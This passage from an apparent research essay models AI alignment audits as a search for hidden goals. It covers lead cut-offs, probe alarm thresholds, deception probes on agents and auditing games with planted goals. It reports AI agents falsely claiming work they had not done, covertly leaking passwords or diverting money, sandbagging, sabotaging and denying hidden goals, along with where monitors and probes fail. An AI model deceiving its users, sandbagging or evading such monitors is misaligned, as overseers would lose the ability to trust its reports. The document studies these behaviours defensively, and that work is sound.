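None of the negative results refutes the lead by itself. The auditor can often refute a lead by finding a harmless cause for it, such as a response to fiction. If she finds no such cause, the lead stays open, as a noise contact does at sea.

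Running the quick tests first saves a lot of time but loses some real leads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list holds one real lead, ten chance hits and nine correlates. A test on held-out data takes half an hour, passes the real lead with probability 0.9, passes all the correlates and stops all the chance hits. Steering takes four hours and passes the real lead with probability 0.8 and a correlate with probability 0.3. Behavioural confirmation takes 20 hours, succeeds with probability 0.6 on the real lead and never succeeds on a correlate.

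Going straight to behavioural confirmation for the whole list takes 400 hours and finds the goal with probability 0.60. Running the three tests in order takes about 118 hours and finds it with probability 0.43. If the auditor leaves out steering, she needs about 208 hours and succeeds with probability 0.54. With 120 hours, she should use all three tests. If she has more time, she could start by going back to the leads that failed only at steering.

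How long the auditor should persist with each lead depends on whether real leads take more or less time to settle than spurious ones. Real leads are probably quicker, because a few prompts on which the model clearly pursues the goal can confirm one, and the lead itself suggests where to look for them. Unless she finds a spurious lead's harmless cause, she has to rule out many prompts, layers and backup mechanisms to refute it. If confirming a real lead takes ten hours on average and refuting a spurious one takes 40, the third row of the earlier table applies, and cutting off investigations raises the chance of success from 0.16 to 0.41. The expectation that real leads settle faster is based on how the tests work, not on measured times. An auditor could check it by recording how long each lead took to settle.

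The expectation doesn't hold for every spurious lead, because wrong labels and chance hits are often quick to expose. Auditors discard these leads before reaching a cut-off, so only the investigation times of leads that survive the quick tests matter for choosing the cut-off.

The argument reverses for a hidden goal that shows only under a rare trigger. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and the auditor can examine 100 prompts an hour. Confirming the lead from behaviour would then take 100 hours on average, much longer than refuting a typical spurious lead. A strict cut-off would therefore discard the goals a developer has most reason to worry about, which are those that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. Ablation would not help either, because removing a feature that is inactive on ordinary prompts doesn't change the model's behaviour on them.

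An auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of goal she is looking for. Suppose that half of all real goals take ten hours to confirm and the other half take 100, while spurious leads still take 40 hours to refute. The return on further work then falls to about a fifth of its starting value after 44 hours. After that it rises, passing its starting value at about 160 hours. By then she would have refuted most spurious leads and confirmed any goal that was easy to confirm, so a surviving lead is increasingly likely to be a goal with a trigger. This holds only if she has been looking for harmless explanations the whole time, since failing to confirm a lead is not in itself a reason to persist.

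Changing the method may help more than spending more hours on the same test. If the auditor doesn't know what triggers a feature, she can activate it directly by steering, and the resulting behaviour may suggest which prompts would activate it naturally. A cut-off needs to limit only her own hours, so a computer can keep searching for inputs that activate the feature while she works on other leads. She should list the leads she sets aside and the tests each has passed, because they still affect what the audit can conclude. Iida and colleagues' result for the end of a search also applies here. With little time left, she should stay with the best open lead, because she would be unlikely to settle a new one.

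## Setting the alarm threshold of a probe

The number of contacts an auditor has to investigate depends on the threshold she sets for her probe, which may score texts or single steps of an AI agent's work. Let d be the probe's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, and φ its false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both. The detection curve plots d against φ for every possible threshold, from (0, 0), where no item raises an alarm, to (1, 1), where every item does.

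### What AUROC leaves out

Papers on probes usually report the AUROC (the AUC used earlier). This is the area under the detection curve, which equals the average of d over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1. An auditor can use only the low end of that range. With 10,000 harmless items, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent means 2,000 false alarms, yet four fifths of the range that the AUROC averages over lies above that rate.

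False alarm rates (φ) below 2 per cent contribute at most 0.02 to the AUROC. A probe that detects nothing until φ reaches 2 per cent, and everything after that, therefore has an AUROC of 0.98. A probe that detects 80 per cent of true cases with no false alarms, and detects the rest evenly as φ rises to 100 per cent, has an AUROC of only 0.90.

Real detectors with similar AUROCs can also detect very different shares of true cases at a low false-positive rate. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with language models that read an agent's actions as text. In one test, BashArena, an agent works on a computer system and in some runs also pursues a hidden side task, such as leaking passwords. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the EFC probe, which combines activations from several layers and words, had an AUROC of 0.980, and the text monitor Claude Haiku 5.5 had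 0.976. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the probe detected 73 per cent of the true cases and Haiku detected 35 per cent. Qwen monitoring its own actions had a lower AUROC than Haiku, 0.957, but detected more of the true cases at that rate, 42 per cent.

Some detectors cannot be set to a low false-positive rate. Another text monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave its highest score to between 4.6 and 11.9 per cent of harmless steps, depending on the agent, if the requests it blocked are counted as top scores. No threshold could therefore bring its false-positive rate down to 1 per cent.

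### The best setting for a given budget

Suppose an audit has N items. Each takes c hours to scan, and each false alarm takes τ hours to investigate. If true cases are rare, nearly all items are harmless, and an item takes c + φτ hours on average. In T hours the auditor gets through T/(c + φτ) items, or all N if she has enough time. While she can't cover them all, she should choose the threshold that maximises

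d/(c + φτ).

This is the effective detection rate under noise, for a scan that covers 1/c items per hour.

The best setting is the point where a tangent drawn from −c/τ on the false-positive axis touches the detection curve. Maximising d/(c + φτ) is the same as maximising d/(φ + c/τ), which is the slope of a line from −c/τ to the point (φ, d) on the curve, and that line is steepest when it just touches the curve. If investigations take longer, −c/τ moves closer to zero, and the tangent touches the curve further to the left, at a stricter threshold.

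If the auditor can scan every item at this setting and still has hours left, she can loosen the threshold without losing coverage. She should loosen it until her hours run out, which happens at a false-positive rate of φ = (T/N − c)/τ. The best false-positive rate is therefore the higher of this value and the one given by the tangent.

A formula for the curve makes the trade-off more concrete. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, use

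d = Kφ/(1 + (K − 1)φ),

where a higher K means a better sensor. For this curve, the tangent touches at φ = √(c/((K − 1)τ)). The table uses their value of K = 100, which gives an AUROC of 0.96.

| Investigation time, in scans | Best false-positive rate | Share of true cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.32% | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.09 |

If an investigation takes as long as 10,000 scans, the auditor does best with a threshold that misses nine out of ten true cases. This threshold makes sense only while she still has unscanned items. It suits a search for a hidden goal that affects many texts, because one detection may be enough to reveal the goal.

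Suppose one of 10,000 texts is a true case. A scan takes 3.6 seconds and an investigation six minutes, so the ratio of investigation time to scan time is 100. With ten hours, the auditor should use the 1 per cent setting, which lets her scan about half of the texts and gives her a 0.25 chance of detecting the true case. Scanning all the texts at this setting and investigating the alarms takes about 20 hours. With 50 hours, she can loosen the threshold to 4 per cent and raise her chance to 0.81. With 100 hours, she can loosen it to 9 per cent and raise her chance to 0.91. If she used the 9 per cent setting with only ten hours, she would scan just 1,000 texts and her chance would be 0.09.

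### A probe for false reports

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can tell when an AI agent misreports its work. The agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as a notice from someone in authority or a corrupted file. A language model then compared each agent's report to the user with the record of its actions, and labelled the report as falsification if the record contradicted an explicit claim in it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads.

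Zhang and colleagues replayed the agent's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations, not the agent's. The probe can therefore detect only what the transcripts reveal. An auditor would need the agent's own activations to find a goal that leaves no trace in the text.

On 37 runs with falsification and 295 without, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 18.9 per cent of the false reports at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, 56.8 per cent at 2 per cent, and all of them at 5 per cent. Going from 1 to 2 per cent triples detections and doubles false alarms, so the 2 per cent setting is better however long an investigation takes relative to a scan. Going from 2 to 5 per cent multiplies detections by 1.8 and false alarms by 2.5. That is worthwhile only if an investigation takes less time than about 51 scans, which is unlikely when a person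 has to read the transcript.

These percentages come from small counts of 7, 21 and 37 runs. If the 1 per cent setting really detected half as many false reports as the 2 per cent setting, a split as uneven as 7 out of 21 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Zhang and colleagues also count detections by run but false alarms by turn, and runs in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms fell on turns independently, the 2 per cent setting would raise at least one alarm in 28 per cent of honest 16-turn runs. The AUROC of 0.979 is too high for that if it compares whole runs, which seems likely given the counts of 37 and 295. If a share x of honest runs raise an alarm at a setting that detects 56.8 per cent of false reports, the AUROC can be at most 1 − 0.432x, so x can't be above 5 per cent. The false alarms would then have to be concentrated in a few runs. An auditor who investigates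 run by run could still face a false-alarm rate more than twice the nominal 2 per cent.

Adding probes made detection worse at the same false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes for concealment and evasive wording, and combined them with the falsification probe in a detector that raises an alarm when any of the three crosses its threshold. At a 2 per cent false-positive rate, the combined detector caught 14 of 39 deceptive runs, whereas the falsification probe alone caught 21 of 37. This is probably because all three probes need stricter thresholds to keep the combined false-positive rate at 2 per cent, while nearly all the deceptive runs in the test involved falsification.

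### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common true cases are. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an alarm is real equal the odds that a randomly chosen item is a true case, multiplied by d/φ. For the falsification probe at the 2 per cent setting, d/φ is 28.4. In the test set, where about one run in nine contained a false report, 78 per cent of alarms would be real. With one true case per 1,000 items, about 3 per cent of alarms would be real, and the auditor would investigate 20 false alarms for a 57 per cent chance of detecting the one true case. At that same frequency, about 2 per cent of alarms would be real at the 1 and 5 per cent settings.

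The agents in *AgentDecept* had deception rates different enough to change the share of a probe's alarms that would be real. The language model judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro had deceived the user in 25 per cent of the runs it could decide, GPT-6 Astra in 1.7 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. If the probe worked equally well on all three, about 90 per cent of its alarms would be real for Gemini, a third for Astra and none for Opus.

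When scanning takes almost no time, the best threshold is the one with the highest ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate (d/φ), where the largest share of alarms are real, much as in Kress and colleagues' model. If one item in 1,000 is a true case, half of the alarms will be real when d/φ is about 1,000, for example with a detection rate of 50 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent.

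Measuring such a low rate takes many harmless items. If a probe raises no alarms on n independent harmless items, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that φ is below about 3/n. To show that φ is below 0.05 per cent, she would need about 6,000 such items with no alarms. With the 295 honest runs in *AgentDecept*, she could show only that φ is below about 1 per cent.

### Stronger probes

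The probes in *Telling FIBS* detected more at strict settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained them on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained statements that the assistant should have known to be false. To check an agent's step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with the answer "No." and once with "Yes.", and used the difference between the two scores.

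They tested the probes on 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, another collection of tasks in which the agent's instructions sometimes include a hidden side task. In one example, the user asked the agent to pay back some friends after a trip, and the agent also transferred money to someone else's account. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the EFC probe detected 73.0 per cent of true cases at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, 83.3 per cent at 2 per cent and 93.6 per cent at 5 per cent. The 1 per cent setting is the best of the three if an investigation takes longer than about 16 scans. At that setting, with one true case per 1,000 steps, about 7 per cent of alarms would be real.

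The table compares the falsification probe with the EFC probe on another agent, Kimi K3, where the AUROC was about the same.

| | AUROC | Detected at 1% | Detected at 2% | Detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe, *AgentDecept* | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Combined detector, *AgentDecept* | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |
| EFC probe on Kimi K3, SHADE-Arena | 0.98 | 64.5% | 75.5% | 89.2% |

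The two studies count differently, so the gap between them isn't purely a difference in quality. Hollinsworth and colleagues count both detections and false alarms by step, and they treat every step after the agent begins its side task as a true case, even if the step is harmless in itself. Runs with Qwen3.5-397B averaged 31 steps, so both rates would be higher for an auditor who reviews whole runs. The best type of probe also varied with the agent. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, a simple linear probe detected 46 per cent at the 1 per cent setting, compared with 29 per cent for the EFC probe.

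In a test closer to an audit, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, so that some denials were lies and others were honest. Their axial probe, a small transformer that reads several layers, had a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight models. At a 2 per cent false-positive rate, it detected a median of 40 per cent of the lies, with a range of 5 to 94 per cent across models. Here too, the AUROC was a poor guide to the detection rate at this false-positive rate. The probe detected 17 per cent of the lies from a model trained to promote itself, where its AUROC was 0.90, but 48 per cent of those from a model with a secret about the user's gender, where its AUROC was 0.81.

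Asking about specific goals gives the auditor a better base rate than scanning ordinary text. If she asks about 200 possible goals and the model has one of them, she can expect about four false alarms at the 2 per cent setting and has a 40 per cent chance of detecting the real goal. She doesn't need labelled examples to set the threshold, because nearly all the model's denials are honest and she can choose the score that only 2 per cent of them exceed.

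Changing the threshold can't compensate for questioning the model in the wrong context. One of the eight models steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only if the system prompt marked them as enterprise users. Under that prompt, the probe detected 94 per cent of the false denials at the 2 per cent setting. When the prompt marked the user as a free customer, the probe flagged 2 per cent of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when the user is a free customer.

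### Whether a false-positive rate carries over

In the SHADE-Arena results, the false-positive rate is 1 per cent by construction, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the harmless steps of the same 14 scenarios they used for testing. An auditor usually has to set her threshold on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues did the same in two other tests, setting the threshold so that each probe flagged 5 per cent of 2,500 honest transcripts held back from its training data, then applying it to new material.

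In the first test, a hint led the model to change its answer to an exam question, and the model then denied that the hint had influenced it. On the larger models, the axial probe flagged 53 to 97 per cent of the lies and 0 to 7 per cent of the honest answers, so the 5 per cent threshold carried over well. On the two smallest models, the axial and EFC probes flagged 20 to 97 per cent of the honest answers. The second test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. On Qwen models with 9 to 397 billion parameters, the axial probe flagged at least 86 per cent of the deceptive answers and at most 4 per cent of the honest ones. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it also flagged most of the honest answers.

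Natarajan and colleagues started from a probe that had a similar problem with new data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and it reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). When Natarajan and colleagues trained it with the same instructions on Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC on sandbagging was 0.518. Averaged over all thresholds, d is then hardly higher than φ, so an alarm gives almost no information about whether the model is deceptive.

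The activations contained the information needed to detect deception. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80 per cent of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of their ten datasets. Most of the drop in performance therefore came from training on one kind of deception and testing on another.

An auditor can measure φ on harmless material that resembles what she will scan, such as output from the clean models she uses to count false targets. If the probe flags 6 per cent of this material at a setting meant to flag 2 per cent, she should plan for 6 per cent or tighten the threshold. Measuring d is harder because it requires true cases, and the examples she can construct may be easier to detect than the real goal.

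### A second model between the probe and the auditor

An auditor can also have a language model read the items a probe flags and forward only the suspicious ones to her. This arrangement is called a *cascade*. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that text monitors take orders of magnitude more compute than their probes, so it makes sense to run the probe on everything and the language model only on the alarms.

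Suppose the language model takes m hours per alarm, forwards a share s of the true cases and a share f of the false alarms. A false alarm then takes m + fτ hours on average instead of τ, and the auditor should maximise

ds/(c + φ(m + fτ)).

Each false alarm now takes less time, so the tangent starts further to the left and touches the curve at a looser threshold. The cascade lets her detect some true cases that a stricter threshold would have missed, which partly makes up for those the language model wrongly dismisses.

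Suppose, using invented times, that a scan takes one second, a check by the language model 30 seconds and a check by a person one hour. The language model passes on to the person 90 per cent of true cases and 5 per cent of false alarms, so the mean time per false alarm falls from an hour to three and a half minutes. With the falsification probe at its 2 per cent setting and one true case per 1,000 items, the mean time per detected case falls from 36 hours to just under three, counting computer time and the auditor's time equally. For the curve with K = 100, adding the language model raises the best false-positive rate from 0.17 to 0.69 per cent, and the probe detects 41 per cent of true cases instead of 14.

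The benefit depends mostly on f, which the auditor has to measure on the probe's false alarms. A language model that flags 5 per cent of ordinary harmless texts may flag a much larger share of the harmless texts that set off the probe, since a story about a liar can trigger both. If the model forwards half of the false alarms, the mean time per detected case is about 20 hours.

Refusals are another practical problem. When Claude Opus 5.5 monitored Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, the provider's safety filter blocked it from scoring about half of the true cases and 5 per cent of the harmless steps. If the auditor treats a refusal as harmless, she loses that half of the true cases at this stage. If she treats it as an alarm, f can't fall below the share of the probe's false alarms that the monitor refuses.

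### Changing the threshold during the search

Kish and colleagues asked whether a searcher should keep the threshold constant. They studied an airborne weapon that flies over an area and attacks the first object its sensor reports as a target. It can attack only once, so a false alarm ends the search instead of using up time. Their first example has one target, equally likely to be anywhere, and an average of 25 false targets. The best constant threshold detects 72 per cent of the targets the sensor passes over. At that threshold, the weapon attacks the real target with probability 0.54 and a false one with probability 0.32.

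If the threshold can change during the search, it should start strict and loosen until, at the end, the weapon attacks anything it detects. A false attack ends the search, so an early one loses much more search time than a late one, which loses very little. But varying the threshold improved on the best constant threshold by at most 3.4 per cent in one example and 3.6 per cent in a second, which had several scattered targets.

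Varying the threshold helped much more when the target was probably near the centre of the area and the weapon searched outwards. When the probability of a false attack was limited to 20 per cent, the best constant threshold was so strict that the weapon had only a 6 per cent chance of attacking the real target. A variable threshold did far better because it could in effect switch the sensor off far from the centre, where almost everything the sensor reported would be a false target.

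A false alarm takes up an auditor's time but doesn't end her search, so she has less reason to loosen the threshold as she goes along. But the allocation rule for regions applies here too, so pd′(φ) should be equal across groups of items of the same size, where p is the probability that the group contains the true case. The threshold should therefore be looser in groups where a true case is more likely.

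Suppose the auditor scans two equally large groups of texts, the true case is in the first with probability 0.8, and she can accept an average false-positive rate of 2 per cent. For the curve with K = 100, she should set the thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 3 per cent in the first group and 1 per cent in the second. This raises her chance of detecting the true case only from 0.67, with one threshold for both groups, to 0.71. If the true case is in the first group with probability 0.99, she should allow a rate of 4 per cent there and ignore the second group, which raises her chance to 0.80. Separate thresholds are therefore useful mainly when she has strong evidence about which group contains the true case.

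## False leads in audits of models with planted goals

An auditor of an ordinary model never learns which hidden goals she missed, so she can't measure her detection rate. Researchers avoid this problem by training a goal into a model and asking auditors who don't know the goal to find it. In such an *auditing game*, the organisers know the answer, so they can count successes, false leads and hours of work.

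### One game, played by people and by agents

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) set the pattern for later games. In it, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue *reward hacking*, earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. The objective shows up as about 50 unusual preferences. For example, according to Boyer's reading-group notes, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the model favours recipes that contain chocolate and marks down advice to see a doctor. To win, an auditor has to trace the preferences to their common source, synthetic documents in the training data. An auditor who notices the preference for chocolate therefore has a real clue, like a searcher who finds a piece of wreckage, but hasn't yet found the goal.

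*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people played the game and three found the objective. With so few teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The same people can't play again, because they now know the answer.

Organisers can restart an AI agent as often as they like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the study behind Boyer's notes, Anthropic gave the same game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, a single run solved the game 13 per cent of the time. The agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

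Boyer says a run takes three to eight hours and describes a combining agent that starts with ten randomly chosen reports. If each run has a 13 per cent chance of naming the goal, at least one of ten reports will name it 75 per cent of the time. The combining agent succeeded only 42 per cent of the time, so it probably often had the right answer among the ten and failed to recognise it. The effective detection rate per hour of agent time is 0.017 to 0.046 for a single run and at most 0.007 to 0.018 for ten runs and a combined answer. The combined answer is still more useful, because anyone relying on single runs would have to work out which 13 per cent were correct.

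Interpretability tools had their best result in this game. Anthropic found that these tools and searching the training data were key to winning, and Boyer concludes that the agent seems to need at least one of the two. He notes that the agent did far worse when the interpretability tools drew on all three sets of training data. Only one set contained the planted documents, so the other two probably added mostly irrelevant hits. Anthropic used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may overstate how well it would do on a new model.

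A second Anthropic agent holds many short conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. According to Boyer, it tries 255 starting ideas twice each and keeps the 60 most concerning conversations. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person has to read the transcripts it flags. Anthropic's agents had trouble with several behaviours, including writing code that only passes the given tests and deliberately doing poor research, both of which can pass for ordinary mistakes.

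### Tools that find evidence without helping the auditor

Testing a tool on one planted goal can't show whether it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 behaviours such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method, KTO, penalises confessions directly. They report that in models trained on documents, KTO cut the share of test prompts that drew a confession from about 51 to 2 per cent.

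The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gave ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each set of tools had 16 runs on every model, or 896 runs in all.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing prompts | 58.0% |
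| Generating the user's messages, with a second model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, a red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change the model's activations helped only on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models trained on conversations, with the same weaker training, success stayed at about 34 per cent. With KTO, the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group.

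Autoencoder features did help in one case. The agent found opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in eight of 16 when it could also see which features were active. Seeing features for AI governance and regulation led it to ask about policy until the bias appeared. If the exponential law holds, its detection rate per run rose about tenfold. Two of the prompt-writing tools, which need no access to the model's internals, found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

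Sheshadri and colleagues first tested tools without the agent, by judging whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

Agents often underuse tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could use text completion without a second model, they never tried it.

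False leads also take the place of useful work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of these agents spent their questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Steering towards honesty made models admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the agents followed up those confessions. If all the models were equally hard to audit, the fall from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent would mean a 42 per cent lower effective detection rate. Under the noise formula, an agent's rate falls this much if it spends about 45 minutes on false leads for every hour of useful work. The agent would find the planted goals in some easy models in any case, so the loss on the others must be larger. Steering may also do harm in other ways.

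The third reason is that agents can fail to recognise a real lead. On a model trained to cheat on coding tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. On a model that grows increasingly enthusiastic, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agents took it for flattery. Testing a tool on its own therefore measures something close to the detection rate λ, while the agent's success also depends on how much time it loses to false contacts and whether it recognises the real one.

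A fair comparison also has to count the work done by the tools. The 25,000 tokens exclude the tools' output, so they leave out the second model's work in the best three tools. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looks for planted biases in medical models, and each use of an interpretability tool takes two of its turns. All three tools helped it find biases about race, but steering lowered its recovery of biases about age by 0.21. *Pando* (2026) gives each interpretability method and a method without internal access the same record of questions and answers. When the model explained its decisions faithfully, prompting alone matched or beat every interpretability method.

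### Games with harmless models

In AuditBench, every target has a planted behaviour, so an agent that always reports one is never entirely wrong. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), the auditor's instructions warn that a model with nothing planted in it will still produce a made-up goal under the prompt the researchers use. These made-up goals are usually generic and change from one answer to the next, so the auditor can test a stated goal by asking again.

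*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) deliberately included harmless models. A team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models, two of which hid their abilities in tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team of three or four people had to identify those two. The first team could also give any model odd but harmless habits that might attract suspicion.

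In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running deception probes. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three harmless models. They correctly suspected one sandbagger, Oak, but cleared the other, Cedar, calling it "the only model that should be deployed". Flagging half of the sandbaggers and all of the harmless models gives a d/φ of 0.5, so a flag was evidence that a model was harmless. The rules counted a detection only if the auditors gave a probability of at least 90 per cent, which probably pushed their stated probabilities up.

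The false leads had ordinary causes. The harmless model Baobab used too many double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits set off the probes. The auditors recognised this but couldn't subtract the effect, so they couldn't mark the false lead and move on. An AI agent that analysed transcripts found it suspicious that Baobab scored 49.9 per cent on a science test, almost exactly half. The auditors distrusted Yew, a copy of a small harmless model with added layers that do nothing, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. A third harmless model, Maple, had high probe scores compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

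The probes had also correctly flagged Cedar on many tasks, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on this, partly because they couldn't tell what the probes were responding to. In this case, false contacts may have done more harm by discrediting a real one than by using up time.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained each model they tested on a single correct answer to see whether its score jumped, as it should if the model had been hiding an ability. This training exposed Cedar and lowered their suspicion of Maple. But Baobab's score also rose, by ten percentage points on the science test, so they continued to suspect it. They ran out of time before training Yew, or training Oak on the hacking tasks where it underperformed. They lowered their suspicion of Oak from 93 to 49 per cent, although later analysis showed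 that training it on those tasks would have raised its score by 35 points.

Taylor and colleagues also looked at autoencoder features after the game, when they knew the answers. The two sandbaggers had active features for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have helped an auditor. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama model was for explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although it had refused nothing. An auditor who saw this feature in a suspect model could have taken it for evidence of sandbagging. Dismissing such a contact requires a comparison with a clean model, and the game's rules didn't allow comparisons with the original model.

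*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge all five models. He classified them all correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97 per cent chance of being one and each harmless model a less than 50 per cent chance.

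The harmless models still gave the researcher false leads. One wrote a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor, but he found no further clear sabotage by that model. In a real audit, the team would have followed this up. On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage by the other two, but its overall reports left this out, and the many minor faults that the harmless models also had obscured it in the average scores. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. Treutlein and colleagues add that the average scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

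### Contacts and costs compared

The table lists the contacts and effort in these games. For AuditBench, the assumption is that the agent always gives ten guesses and that at most one is right.

| Audit | Contacts raised | False contacts | Effort | Planted targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, easier trial game | 2 models, one only moderately suspect | 0 | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 |
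| The same, final game, first phase | 7 pairs of model and task | 6 | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 |
| The same, final game, second phase | 8 pairs of model and task | 4 | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Not reported | Some on the harmless models, number not reported | 2 hours, plus Petri's conversations | 3 of 3 |
| Anthropic, ten runs combined | 10 reports | About 8.7 | At least 30–80 agent-hours | 42% |
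| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 10 guesses | About 9.6 | 25,000 tokens | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 10 guesses | About 9.4 | 25,000 tokens, plus a second model | 58.0% |

Two of the human audits provide enough data for a rough estimate of the effective detection rate. In the trial game, the auditors had eight person-hours per model and found one of two sandbaggers, which gives 0.09 per hour. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor had 24 minutes per model and found three out of three saboteurs. That result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true detection probability as low as 37 per cent, so his rate was at least 1.1 per hour, not counting Petri's work. Most of the difference is probably due to the targets, since the saboteurs he audited did nothing to hide. An effective rate would be misleading for the first phase of the final game, because an auditor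 who flags nearly every model will also catch some guilty ones.

The totals combine scanning and investigation, so they don't give the investigation time τ. Without τ, nobody can say how much of the 160 person-hours went on false leads, or how much a better scan would have helped. AuditBench doesn't provide τ either, because its scoring model checks each guess against the known answer almost at once. The agent makes about 28 guesses for each success when it can only chat, and about 17 with the best tool, and in a real audit somebody would have to investigate each one.

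### Whether planted goals are too easy to find

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident, as Sheshadri and colleagues concede about their own models. They planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of training, which changes a small and readable part of the network, whereas a natural goal might be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests tools in a similar way, calls it unclear whether the tools' benefits on planted behaviours transfer to natural ones. There is some evidence from released models, where Boyer reports that Anthropic's investigator found harmful content but missed subtler behaviour such as blackmail.

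Some planted goals could be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about underperforming in writing, where an auditor might have read it. A model that works out for itself when to sandbag could leave more traces or resist auditors more cleverly.

A planted behaviour can also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues required only that the behaviour be stronger than in the untrained model. If an auditor misses a behaviour that the model seldom shows, this may be partly because the behaviour was planted weakly.

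The usual reply to the objection, that error can't be measured without known answers, is correct. If an auditor reports that an ordinary model has no hidden goal, nobody can tell whether she is right. But this justifies planted goals only as a way to measure error on planted goals. The success rates in AuditBench depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and in 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The ranking of tools also changes, since the interpretability tools that helped on the easiest group hurt performance on the models trained with KTO. A developer who wants a cautious estimate should therefore use the hardest group, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

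### Whether false-lead rates carry over

The objection about planted goals concerns the detection rate λ. False contacts come mostly from the rest of the model and from the auditor's methods, so their rate could be similar in the games and in real audits even if λ is not. However, the games also give reasons to expect a different false-contact rate in a real audit.

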